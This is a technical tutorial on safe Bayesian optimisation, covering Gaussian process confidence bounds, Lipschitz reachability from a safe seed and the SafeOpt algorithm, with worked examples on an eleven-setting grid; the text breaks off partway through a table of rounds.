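# Safe Bayesian optimisation: searching only what can be reached safely from a known safe starting point

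## The problem and the statistical tools it rests on

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for tuning an unknown system by experiment when some settings would cause damage and nobody knows in advance exactly which. The system may be a robot, a chemical process or a patient. Each experiment takes time or causes wear, so the methods look for a good setting in few trials. Unlike ordinary tuning, they also require every trial to stay at or above a fixed safety limit. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its usual form and introduced an algorithm for it called SafeOpt.

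*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes one of the first hardware tests, on a small four-rotor aircraft. The team tuned two gains, which set how strongly the position controller reacts to an error in position and to the aircraft's velocity. Each trial was a five-second flight with a one-metre change of position, scored on tracking error and control effort. The search range held 10,000 pairs of gains, each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, and the team deliberately included positive gains, which certainly crash the aircraft. Starting from (−0.4, −0.4), which flew stably but poorly, a modified SafeOpt improved the response markedly in 30 flights and tested no pair below the safety limit. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with the unstable controller at (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain.

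In medicine, the stakes are higher and the measurements are worse. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease through implanted electrodes. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) describes the adjustment of its settings as slow trial and error that is open to clinician bias. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) points out that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. The tolerable range also differs from patient to patient, so a single table of limits cannot suit everyone.

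### What counts as safe

Let D be the set of available settings and f an unknown function that gives the true performance of each. In round t the experimenter picks a setting xₜ and observes yₜ = f(xₜ) + noise. The aim is to find a setting where f is as large as possible, subject to

f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t,

where h is the safety threshold. The condition applies to the true value, which nobody ever sees, and not to the noisy reading. Since the data are random, methods promise it with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, for a small δ that the user picks.

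Here f measures both performance and safety, which is often too crude. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose shortest path may pass close to an obstacle. The paper therefore allows separate safety functions, such as the smallest distance to the obstacle during a flight, each with its own limit. The statistics are the same in both versions, and the single-function version is easier to follow.

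Several related methods have weaker safety requirements. In constrained Bayesian optimisation, only the final answer has to respect the limit, and the search may cross it to learn where it lies. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) places methods that allow a limited number of failures between that setting and the safe one. It also describes crash constraints, where a bad setting aborts the experiment and returns no score, only the fact that it failed. Methods for this case learn to avoid the crash region partly by crashing. Cautious methods keep risk low without excluding failure. For example, *Cautious Bayesian Optimization* (Girbés-Juan, Moll and colleagues, 2023) tunes a simulated line-following robot under chance constraints, which cap the model's estimated probability of a violation. These weaker requirements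 may be enough for a laboratory pendulum that takes a minute to set up again after it topples, but they are hard to defend when the failure is a seizure.

### Gaussian process regression, with one data point

Bayesian optimisation repeatedly fits a probabilistic model to all measurements so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes this loop running live on six rats. After each response in a behavioural task, the computer added the reaction time to the data, refitted the model and changed the stimulation amplitude before the next trial. In all six animals, the search settled on a non-zero amplitude.

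The model is nearly always a Gaussian process (GP). Of 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, they found one that used something else. A GP is a probability distribution over functions under which the values of f at any finite list of settings are jointly normal. Its prior, the distribution before any data, consists of a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two settings. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

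k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale. Two settings one length scale apart have correlation 0.61; at three length scales the correlation is 0.01, and a measurement at one says almost nothing about the other. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a kernel that allows rougher functions and set the length scale to 0.05 for both gains, on the view that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 can alter performance a great deal.

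After t measurements the posterior is again a GP, with mean and variance

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σₙ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σₙ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

Here yₜ lists the measurements, kₜ(x) lists the covariances between x and the measured settings, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the measured settings, σₙ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, while the variance depends on which settings were measured but not on the values obtained.

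With one measurement the matrices shrink to single numbers. Suppose the settings lie on a line, with ℓ = 1, σₙ² = 0.25 and threshold h = 0, and a trial at x = 0 returns y = 2. Then K + σₙ² = 1.25, and writing k for k(x, 0),

μ(x) = 2k / 1.25 = 1.6k and σ²(x) = 1 − k² / 1.25 = 1 − 0.8k².

The estimate at the tested setting is 1.6, not 2, because the noise makes the model discount the reading towards the prior mean of zero. The interval μ ± βσ, where β is the confidence multiplier, gives a range of plausible values. For β = 2 it looks like this:

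| Setting x | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | μ − 2σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 2.64 |
| 0.77 | 1.19 | 0.75 | −0.30 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 | −0.71 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | 2.02 |

The lower end of the interval stays above the threshold as far as |x| = 0.60. If the interval can be trusted, one trial at 0 has therefore certified a range of untested settings. Halving the length scale halves that range, to |x| = 0.30, on the same data, so what gets certified depends heavily on the kernel.

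### Why the usual search rule tests unsafe settings

GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound, is a standard rule for choosing the next experiment. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed it and proved the first general bounds on how fast it closes in on the maximum. The rule is

xₜ = the setting that maximises μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x).

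A setting can score well because its predicted value is high or because the prediction is uncertain, so the search both exploits and explores. In the example, the upper end of the interval peaks at x = ±0.77, so GP-UCB would try one of those points next. The lower end there is −0.30, and under the model, the value has about a 5% chance of being below the threshold.

The rule favours settings whose outcomes are uncertain, and that uncertainty makes them impossible to certify as safe. The proofs for GP-UCB concern regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable value, which a few terrible early trials barely affect. In tests by Sui and colleagues on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries, GP-UCB broke the safety limit rather quickly. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found a related problem in simulated patients. When the treatment effect was small relative to the noise, standard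 methods sampled the edges of the parameter space far too often, because the variance is largest there. On a stimulator, the upper edges are the strongest currents and the longest pulses.

### What has to be assumed

Restricting the search to certified settings is the obvious repair, but it needs two things that no algorithm can supply for itself.

The first is a safe seed, written S₀, which consists of one or more settings known to satisfy the limit before the search begins. Without it, the first trial could violate the limit. In the example above, the interval before any data is [−2, 2] at every setting, so no setting can be certified as safe. Placing the prior mean well above the threshold would certify settings from the outset, but that amounts to assuming a seed. For robots, seeds often come from a simulator or from engineering knowledge. They may perform badly, but they need some margin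 above the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a threshold equal to the starting controller's own performance would make it impossible to classify any neighbouring setting as safe.

The second is a regularity assumption, which limits how much f can change between tested points. Sui and colleagues call the task without assumptions "hopeless", and this is literally true. If f can take any value anywhere, then for any untested setting some function fits all the data and fails there, so no number of good results makes that setting less doubtful.

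The simplest such assumption limits the slope. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its value never changes by more than L per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where d is the distance between settings. If f(0) = 2 exactly, h = 0 and L = 4, then every setting within 0.5 of zero is safe, whatever else f does. Repeating this step from each newly safe setting leads to the reachable set, the most that a cautious search can ever certify.

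The other assumption measures complexity relative to the kernel. Functions of the form f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at various settings, together with the limits of such sums, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k. The RKHS norm of such a sum is

‖f‖ₖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

A function's norm is larger the taller the function is and the more abruptly it changes relative to the kernel's length scale. With the squared exponential kernel, a function that drops from 1 to −1 over two length scales can have a norm as low as 1.5. If it makes the same drop in half a length scale, its norm is at least 4.1. Most safety proofs assume a known number B with ‖f‖ₖ ≤ B.

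The two assumptions are related. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, an RKHS norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. The reverse does not hold, because a function can have a small Lipschitz constant and still have a kink, which this kernel's RKHS excludes.

### One bound for every setting and every round

In the worked example, a setting at the edge of the certified stretch has a 2.3% chance of lying below the threshold. Thirty independent trials at that risk would have about an even chance of at least one violation. Real trials are correlated and most lie further inside the stretch, so this calculation only illustrates how risk accumulates. Guaranteeing safety for the whole run therefore requires intervals that hold in all rounds simultaneously.

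The intervals must also hold at all settings simultaneously, including those never tested. The algorithm checks thousands of intervals and picks its next trial from the settings that look safe. If the lower bounds at a few settings are too high by chance, the algorithm can wrongly certify those settings as safe.

Srinivas and colleagues handle both with a union bound. At one setting in one round, the chance that f lies outside μ ± βσ is at most exp(−β²/2). Adding this up over all |D| settings, and giving later rounds a shrinking share of the permitted failure probability δ, yields

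βₜ = √(2 ln(|D| π²t² / 6δ)).

They write the quantity under the root as βₜ, but here β always means the multiplier itself. For 10,000 settings and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 5.0 in the first round and 6.2 in the thirtieth. The quadrotor experiment used a multiplier of 2. With a multiplier of 5, the single reading in the worked example gives a lower end of −0.64 even at the tested setting, so the interval doesn't show that any setting is safe. A second reading of 2 at the same setting raises the lower end to 0.11.

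That calculation treats f as a random draw from the GP, but the drone has one performance function, fixed before the first flight. A Bayesian guarantee averages over all the functions the prior might have produced, so a particular drone may have a function for which it fails. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that in SafeOpt's setting f is fixed and unknown, and only the noise is random. A guarantee in this setting covers every function with norm at most B, so even an adversary could choose f within that bound, as Berkenkamp and colleagues remark in the 2021 paper.

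The posterior standard deviation still serves, with a different justification. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that with noise-free data σ(x) equals the largest possible error of the prediction at x over all functions of norm 1. So a function of norm B can miss the prediction by at most Bσ(x), and B itself is the multiplier. Noise adds a second term. In the version that Fiedler and colleagues report as the most common in current analyses, due to Chowdhury and Gopalan,

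βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R bounds the size of the noise in a statistical sense and γₜ₋₁, the information gain, is the most that t − 1 measurements could reveal about f under the GP.

Neither assumption implies the other. For kernels such as the squared exponential on a continuous range, a random draw from the GP has infinite RKHS norm with probability one, so someone who assumes the function is such a draw cannot also assume a finite bound B on its norm. The draws are rougher than functions with finite norm, though Kanagawa and colleagues show that under suitable conditions they belong to a slightly larger RKHS. On a finite grid the conflict disappears because, as Sui and colleagues note, every function has a finite norm with the usual kernels. The assumption then restricts the function only through the value of B, which Fiedler and colleagues consider very difficult to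 derive from reasonable prior knowledge. According to Stenger and colleagues, experimenters in most applications skip the derivation and fix the multiplier at a value such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the proof.

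## Which settings can be certified from a safe start

If the confidence intervals hold, they limit f at the settings already tested, but the search still needs a rule for stepping to untested ones. The version of SafeOpt that Sui and colleagues analysed in 2015 uses a rule based on the Lipschitz constant. How far a search can get by repeating such steps is a question of geometry and doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm.

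### The one-step operator and its limit

Without noise, a test at x′ certifies every setting x with f(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h. With noise, no finite number of repeats reveals f(x′) exactly, so Sui and colleagues also subtract ε, the error that remains. For a set S of settings already known to be safe, they define the one-step reachability operator

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h}.

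Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the seed, gives the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀) in the limit. When D is finite, the set stops growing after at most |D| − |S₀| steps, because each step before then adds at least one setting. A single step may require many experiments, since learning f to within ε at even one setting may take many trials.

The operator uses the true f, so no algorithm can compute the reachable set during a run. It serves as a yardstick for judging algorithms afterwards. In place of the global maximum, Sui and colleagues take as their benchmark the ε-reachable maximum,

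max f(x) over all x in R̄_ε(S₀),

which is the reachable optimum. Since f is also the safety function here, the global maximum is itself safe whenever any setting is. A search that misses it does so for lack of proof, and not because the setting is dangerous.

### An example with eleven settings

Let the settings be the whole numbers from 0 to 10, with threshold h = 0 and these true values:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
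|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Only setting 6 is unsafe. Neighbouring values differ by at most 0.9, so L = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant. With ε = 0, a setting with value v certifies every setting within distance v.

With {1} as the seed, the first step adds 0, 2 and 3, because setting 1 has value 2.0. In the second step, setting 2 covers everything up to 4 and setting 3 everything up to 5, which gives {0, …, 5}. The third step adds nothing, because setting 4, with value 1.2, reaches no further than 5, and setting 5, with value 0.3, reaches only itself. The reachable optimum is therefore 2.5, at setting 2. The rule never certifies setting 10, which has the best safe value, 3.1.

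The next table changes the conditions. Unless it states otherwise, the seed is {1}, ε = 0 and L = 1.

| Conditions | Final set | Best value in it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 to 5 | 2.5 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0 to 4 | 2.5 |
| ε = 0.5, seed {0} | 0 | 1.2 |
| Seed {10} | 7 to 10 | 3.1 |
| L = 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| L = 0.5 (invalid) | 0 to 7, including the unsafe 6 | 2.5 |
| f(6) = 0.1 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 |

Raising ε to 0.5 shortens every reach by 0.5. The set grows to {0, 1, 2} and then to {0, …, 4}, where it stops because setting 4 has a reach of only 0.7 and setting 5 is at distance 1. The final set shrinks in jumps as ε increases. Any ε up to 0.2 gives the same final set as exact knowledge, though the search may take an extra step. Between 0.2 and 1, the final set lacks only setting 5, and above 1 the search cannot leave the seed.

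The effect of an error of 0.5 depends on the seed. A seed at setting 0 has value 1.2, which leaves 0.7 after the allowance. That is too little to certify setting 1, so the search stops, although setting 1 would have let it reach every setting up to 4. With ε = 0, the same seed certifies setting 1 and eventually reaches every setting from 0 to 5. A seed at 10 leads to the other safe region and the global maximum. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that adding settings to the seed never shrinks the reachable set. With a single safety function, every certificate comes from a single x′, so several seeds together reach exactly the union of what each reaches alone. Here the seed {1, 10} reaches every safe setting.

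L = 3 is also a valid but loose bound. With it, the rule gives 2.0 − 3 = −1 for both neighbours of setting 1 and certifies neither. Any L above 2 has the same result from this seed.

L = 0.5 is invalid because f changes faster than that. In the second step, the rule computes 2.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 for setting 6 from setting 2 and certifies it, although its true value is −0.5. The rule also certifies setting 7, but its value of 0.4 is too small to certify setting 8, so the best value stays at 2.5 despite the violation. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that in real systems, too, a wrong constant makes the search either too conservative or unsafe. Too large an L is easier to notice, because a search that never starts suggests the problem, whereas a search with too small an L appears successful until something breaks.

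In their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the slopes of functions drawn from the GP. This was reasonable because the test functions came from the same GP, but someone tuning a real machine cannot be sure that the function they are optimising fits the GP they chose.

In the last row of the table, every setting is safe, but the final set is still 0 to 5. So the search can stop even without an unsafe gap.

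### Why Lipschitz certificates cannot cross a gap

Take first a continuous range of settings that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Measure distance along straight lines in the usual way, and let L be valid. Suppose the rule certifies x from x′, so that

f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h.

Any point z on the line between x and x′ is at least as close to x′ as x is, so f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, z) ≥ h as well, and the same step certifies z. Since L is valid, z is safe, with f(z) ≥ h + ε. Each step therefore adds x together with a line of safe points leading back to a setting already in the set.

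Repeating the argument for each step shows that every setting in the reachable set has an unbroken path of safe settings back to the seed. If unsafe settings completely separate two regions, no such path exists between them, so the rule can never get from one to the other. Better measurements do not help, because the argument already covers ε = 0, and neither does a smaller L that is still valid. In the example, the rule got past setting 6 only with L = 0.5, which is invalid.

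With several safety functions the result needs a condition. Berkenkamp and colleagues define the operator for functions gᵢ, each with threshold zero, as

R_ε(S) = S ∪ ⋂ᵢ {x : some x′ in S has gᵢ(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ 0}.

The rule may use a different x′ for each function. Suppose the settings range from 0 to 2, with L = 1, ε = 0 and seeds at both ends. Suppose also that g₁ is 1.2 at 0, 0.2 at 1, −0.1 at 1.5 and 0.2 at 2, with straight lines between, and that g₂ is its mirror image. The seed at 0 guarantees that g₁ is at least 0.2 at setting 1, and the seed at 2 guarantees the same for g₂, so the rule certifies setting 1. Setting 1 is safe, but it is cut off from both seeds because g₂ is negative at 0.5 and g₁ is negative at 1.5. This can happen only with at least two seeds in separate regions. If the search starts from a single connected region on a line, all the certifying settings lie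 on the same side of the gap, and the original argument applies to each function in turn.

### Narrow passages and the spacing of the grid

Even where a safe path exists, the search may not be able to follow it. Let the settings lie on a line at spacing Δ, with the seed on one side of some setting z. If the search is to get past z, then

f(z) ≥ h + ε + LΔ.

The search can get past z in two ways. In the first, z itself certifies a setting x beyond it. Since x is at least Δ away, the definition of the operator directly gives f(z) ≥ h + ε + LΔ. In the second, some x′ before z certifies a setting x beyond z, so f(x′) ≥ h + ε + L·d(x′, x). Since f can fall by at most L·d(x′, z) between x′ and z, f(z) is at least h + ε + L·d(z, x), which is again at least h + ε + LΔ. Jumping over a low point therefore requires the same margin at that point as stepping on it. Conversely, if every setting along the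 way has this margin, each one certifies the next.

In the example with ε = 0, the required margin is 1. Setting 5 has a value of 0.3, so the search stops there, which is why raising f(6) from −0.5 to 0.1 did not change the result.

A finer grid lowers the required margin. If f(6) stays at 0.1, the values are joined by straight lines and the settings are 0.1 apart, the margin falls to 0.1, which is exactly the lowest value on the route. With exact knowledge, the search can now reach setting 10, and the reachable optimum rises from 2.5 to 3.1 even though the system is unchanged.

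Refining the grid removes LΔ from the required margin but not ε. An error of 0.05 raises the required margin to 0.15, and the search stops at 5.8, where f is 0.14. Reducing the error takes more trials near the threshold. If those trials only average out independent noise, halving the error takes about four times as many. Cutting the grid spacing to a tenth also multiplies the number of settings by about ten for one parameter and a hundred for two.

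In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) built a test function around this difficulty. The seed is at 0, and between 0 and 2.3 the function comes very close to the threshold. The safe optimum lies beyond this passage, so the search has to learn the values in the passage to within a very small error. A local optimum at −2.5 is easier to reach. They compared their own method with a version of SafeOpt that certifies settings from the GP and uses L only to choose experiments. Averaged over 50 runs, SafeOpt took more trials to get through the passage when L was too low or too high. L could not make those runs unsafe because it was not used for certification. Because the function was designed to pose this difficulty, the test shows that the difficulty is real but not how common it is.

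### From the reachable set to the true safe set

Four sets have come up so far. For one safety function and a valid L, they are nested:

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ R̄₀(S₀) ⊆ connected part of the true safe set containing the seed ⊆ true safe set.

If the seed has settings in several regions, the connected part is all of those regions together. On a grid, it consists of the settings that can be reached from the seed by moving between neighbouring safe settings.

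The first inclusion holds because a smaller ε makes every certificate easier to obtain. The second follows from the path argument, and the third holds by definition. In the original example with seed {1} and ε = 0.5, the four sets are, in order, settings 0 to 4, 0 to 5, 0 to 5 again, and everything except 6. With f(6) = 0.1 they are 0 to 4, 0 to 5, all eleven settings, and all eleven again. The search misses setting 10 in both cases. In the original example this is because of a gap, and no choice of grid or measurement can make setting 10 reachable. With f(6) = 0.1 the grid is too coarse, so a finer one can solve the problem.

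Authors differ on which of these sets to call reachable. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) say the reachable safe set can be defined as the connected component containing the starting point, and that exploring it is the best one can hope for. On a continuous range with exact knowledge, this is nearly the same as R̄₀(S₀). If f stays at least some m > 0 above the threshold along a path of finite length, every point on the path certifies everything within m/L of it, so finitely many steps cover the whole path. This argument can fail only where the path touches the threshold. With a coarse grid or a sizeable ε, the connected component can be much larger than the set the rule can certify.

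Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, measure their algorithm against a more demanding set that doesn't depend on the seed, all settings with a safety value of at least h + ε. For ε = 0.5, this set in the example is 0 to 4 and 8 to 10, with a best value of 3.1. They state that it contains R̄_ε(S₀) for every seed. It does contain each setting the operator adds, since that setting's value is at least f(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h + ε. But a seed needs only to be safe, so its value can be below h + ε. Setting 5 as a seed, with value 0.3, is a counterexample.

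Regret depends on the value it is measured against. Sui and colleagues ran their algorithm on 100 random functions over a 50 by 50 grid of settings, with 100 seeds for each function, and measured regret against the best value in R̄₀(S₀). The unrestricted GP-UCB rule had negative regret, which means that it found values above the reachable optimum. Bottero and colleagues saw the same with an unrestricted method on 50 random functions of two parameters. On functions like these, staying safe therefore means missing higher values, and a safe method's regret doesn't include that loss, so the method can have zero regret and still be well below the best safe setting.

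### Can any algorithm certify more?

Sui and colleagues state that no algorithm able to learn f only up to ε can certify a setting outside R̄_ε(S₀) as safe. They call this easy to see and give no proof. The claim is correct given exact knowledge and only the Lipschitz bound. It can be proved with a second function that fits all the same data.

Let R̄ stand for R̄₀(S₀), and suppose that the experimenter knows f exactly everywhere in it. Define

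q(z) = the largest value of f(x′) − L·d(x′, z) over all x′ in R̄.

The function q obeys the Lipschitz bound because it is the maximum of functions that do. It agrees with f on R̄. It is below h everywhere outside R̄, since otherwise the operator would have certified another setting. So f and q fit the same data and satisfy the same assumption, but under q every setting outside R̄ is unsafe. An algorithm that guarantees safety for all functions with Lipschitz constant L therefore must not test any setting outside R̄.

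In the example, q equals f at settings 0 to 5 and then takes the values −0.7, −1.7, −2.7, −3.7 and −4.7 at settings 6 to 10. An experimenter who has measured settings 0 to 5 perfectly cannot tell whether the value at setting 10 is 3.1 or −4.7. Choosing experiments more cleverly would not help, because every experiment that could distinguish the two functions might break the limit.

The claim is too strong for ε > 0. The same construction, lowered by ε, shows that knowing f only to within ε may not be enough to certify anything more. But an algorithm uses the lower end of a confidence interval, which may be closer than ε to the true value. With ε = 0.5 in the example, setting 5 is outside R̄_ε(S₀), yet the rule still certifies it if the lower end at setting 4 is 1.1 and the true value there is 1.2. A search using this rule can therefore count on covering R̄_ε(S₀) once its errors are at most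 ε, and it can cover at most R̄₀(S₀) as long as its intervals contain the true values.

The other, more important limitation is that someone who knows more about f may be able to rule out q, which has kinks and may fall steeply, as the Lipschitz bound allows. Suppose f is known to be a quadratic function of one parameter, and the seed {0, 1, 2} has the exact values 4, 2.2 and 0.8. Only one quadratic passes through these points, f(x) = 0.2(x − 5)² − 1. It is negative from 3 to 7 and positive from 8 to 10, so the experimenter can go straight to 10, where the value is 4. Even with the smallest valid Lipschitz constant on this grid, 1.8, the Lipschitz rule certifies nothing beyond the seed.

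This extra reach depends on precise data and on f being quadratic. An error of 0.01 in each of the three seed values can shift the prediction at setting 10 by as much as 1.61. Setting 10 has enough margin to remain certified. At setting 8 the possible shift is 0.97, more than its value of 0.8, so the experimenter can no longer certify it. If f is not quadratic, the experimenter cannot detect this from the values at 0, 1 and 2.

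Amani and colleagues turn this kind of knowledge into a general method. Their algorithm, which needs no Lipschitz constant, first samples at random within the seed and then chooses among all settings whose GP lower bound is above the threshold. For kernels that describe functions with finitely many coefficients, it is enough for the seed to contain as many suitably independent settings as there are coefficients. That means d settings for a linear function of d parameters without a constant term, and three for a quadratic in one parameter. For the squared exponential kernel, their analysis requires a number of settings that grows like (d + log(T/ε))ᵈ, where T is the number of rounds, and this quickly becomes too many to easily know as safe in advance.

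In the paper's simulations, with 100 settings in two dimensions and 30 repetitions, the method had lower regret with a large seed than SafeOpt and a related algorithm, whose reachable sets did not include the global optimum. It performed poorly with a small seed, because random sampling inside the seed gave too little information about the settings outside it.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents the related algorithm, which keeps the Lipschitz operator. It makes a more careful statement than the 2015 paper, noting that a search from an arbitrary seed is not guaranteed to find the global optimum, for instance when the safe region around the optimum is "topologically separate" from the seed's.

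Even the 2015 paper assumes a bound B on the RKHS norm of f as well as the Lipschitz bound, and the norm of q may well exceed B. The impossibility argument therefore doesn't cover the full set of assumptions behind SafeOpt's safety proof. It does apply to methods whose safety depends on L without a norm bound, such as the Lipschitz-only algorithm of Fiedler and colleagues.

Other papers build different assumptions into the operator. Bottero and colleagues derive it from the GP posterior, while *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces L·d(x′, x) with the RKHS norm times a distance computed from the kernel. The "reachable optimum" in a convergence proof can therefore be a different value in each of these papers, even for the same system and seed.

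## How SafeOpt chooses each experiment

SafeOpt, as Sui and colleagues published it in 2015, applies the reachability operator during a run by replacing f(x′) − ε with the lower end of a confidence interval. Stenger and colleagues call this use of confidence bounds the most popular way of identifying a safe set. SafeOpt also adds a rule for choosing which certified setting to measure next. The user supplies the grid D, the GP prior, the Lipschitz constant L, the seed S₀ and the threshold h. The accuracy ε is used only to decide when to stop.

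### The steps of one round

Before the first experiment, each seed setting has the interval [h, ∞), since the user vouches that it is safe and nothing more. Every other setting has the whole real line. Once there are readings, the GP gives each setting its usual interval, Qₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) ± βₜσₜ₋₁(x), and SafeOpt keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier rounds:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x).

Let ℓₜ(x) and uₜ(x) be the lower and upper ends of Cₜ(x), and let wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x) be its width. If every Qₜ(x) contains f(x), so does their intersection. The intersection also ensures that lower ends never fall and upper ends never rise. The GP's own intervals don't guarantee this, because a new reading can pull the mean down and the multiplier βₜ usually grows over time. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also uses the intersection, so that a later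 increase in uncertainty cannot undo a certificate. However, if a lower end is too high by chance, it stays too high for the rest of the run, regardless of later readings. Berkenkamp and colleagues need the intersection for their proofs but relax it in the practical version of their algorithm.

The next step updates the certified safe set:

Sₜ = ⋃ {x′ in D : ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h}, with the union over all x in Sₜ₋₁.

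In round 1, the lower end at each seed setting is exactly h, so each seed certifies only itself and S₁ = S₀. After that, the set can grow but never shrink. Sui and colleagues (2018) prove this by induction. The setting that certified x′ in one round is still in the set in the next, and its lower end has not fallen, so it still certifies x′. A newly certified setting can certify others from the following round, because the union runs over Sₜ₋₁.

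SafeOpt then looks for expanders. For each certified setting x it counts

gₜ(x) = the number of settings x′ outside Sₜ with uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

and the expanders are

Gₜ = {x in Sₜ : gₜ(x) > 0}.

Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the count is the number of settings the algorithm could add to the safe set if a measurement at x matched the upper end of the confidence interval there.

The potential maximisers are

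Mₜ = {x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) ≥ the largest ℓₜ(x′) over all x′ in Sₜ}.

A certified setting outside Mₜ cannot be the best, because its upper bound is below a value that some other setting is sure to reach.

SafeOpt uses the lower ends of the confidence intervals to decide which settings are safe, because a certificate has to hold for every value the data still allow. Using the upper ends would certify settings just because little was known about them. SafeOpt does use the upper ends to decide which settings are worth testing, so that it doesn't discard a useful setting just because nobody has measured it well. It may ignore a setting only if even the best value still possible there would neither certify anything new nor beat the current best.

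The next experiment is the most uncertain member of the two sets together:

xₜ = the setting in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ with the largest wₜ(x).

The experimenter tests xₜ, adds the reading to the GP and starts the next round.

Safety depends only on Sₜ. The guarantee in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) requires every test to lie in Sₜ, but doesn't depend on how the algorithm picks among the members. The paper defines expanders without using upper ends, as certified settings outside Mₜ that are the nearest certified neighbour of some uncertified setting. A poor definition of Gₜ or Mₜ cannot cause a violation, though it can waste experiments or leave territory unexplored.

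Testing the most uncertain certified setting, whether or not it is in Gₜ or Mₜ, would also be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues reject this as wasteful because it learns the whole function, including parts that don't matter for expansion or for finding the optimum. They observe that under SafeOpt's rule, early tests go almost entirely to expansion, since the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the certified set. Once readings there come close to the threshold, the search alternates between expanding and optimising. Bottero and colleagues object that interval width is still only a proxy, because a wide interval at x shows that the value there is uncertain, but not that a test at x would settle whether some other setting is safe.

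When performance and safety are separate functions, Mₜ is computed from the performance intervals, and Sₜ and Gₜ from the safety intervals. The version by Berkenkamp and colleagues tests the setting with the widest interval for any of the functions, so the choice depends on the units used. In the 2018 paper, Sui and colleagues give temperature and gripping force as two quantities that are hard to compare this way. Their later algorithm, StageOpt, expands the certified set before optimising, so it never has to compare a safety interval with a performance interval.

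### Six rounds on the eleven-setting grid

This example reuses the settings 0 to 10 with h = 0, L = 1 and seed {1}, where exact knowledge would certify every setting up to 5. The GP has a squared exponential kernel with length scale 2 and prior standard deviation 1.5, and the noise variance is 0.25. The multiplier is fixed at 2 to keep the numbers readable, so the example shows how the method works but carries no formal guarantee. The readings are invented. The table gives Cₜ for the certified settings, and a dash marks a setting not yet certified.

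| Round | Latest reading | Setting 0 | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Expanders | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | 0 to ∞ | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 at 1 | – | 0.85 to 2.75 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 at 1 | 0.18 to 3.23 | 1.25 to 2.63 | 0.18 to 3.23 | – | – | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.6 at 2 | 0.18 to 2.80 | 1.40 to 2.63 | 1.50 to 3.17 | 0.50 to 3.55 | – | 2, 3 | 3 |
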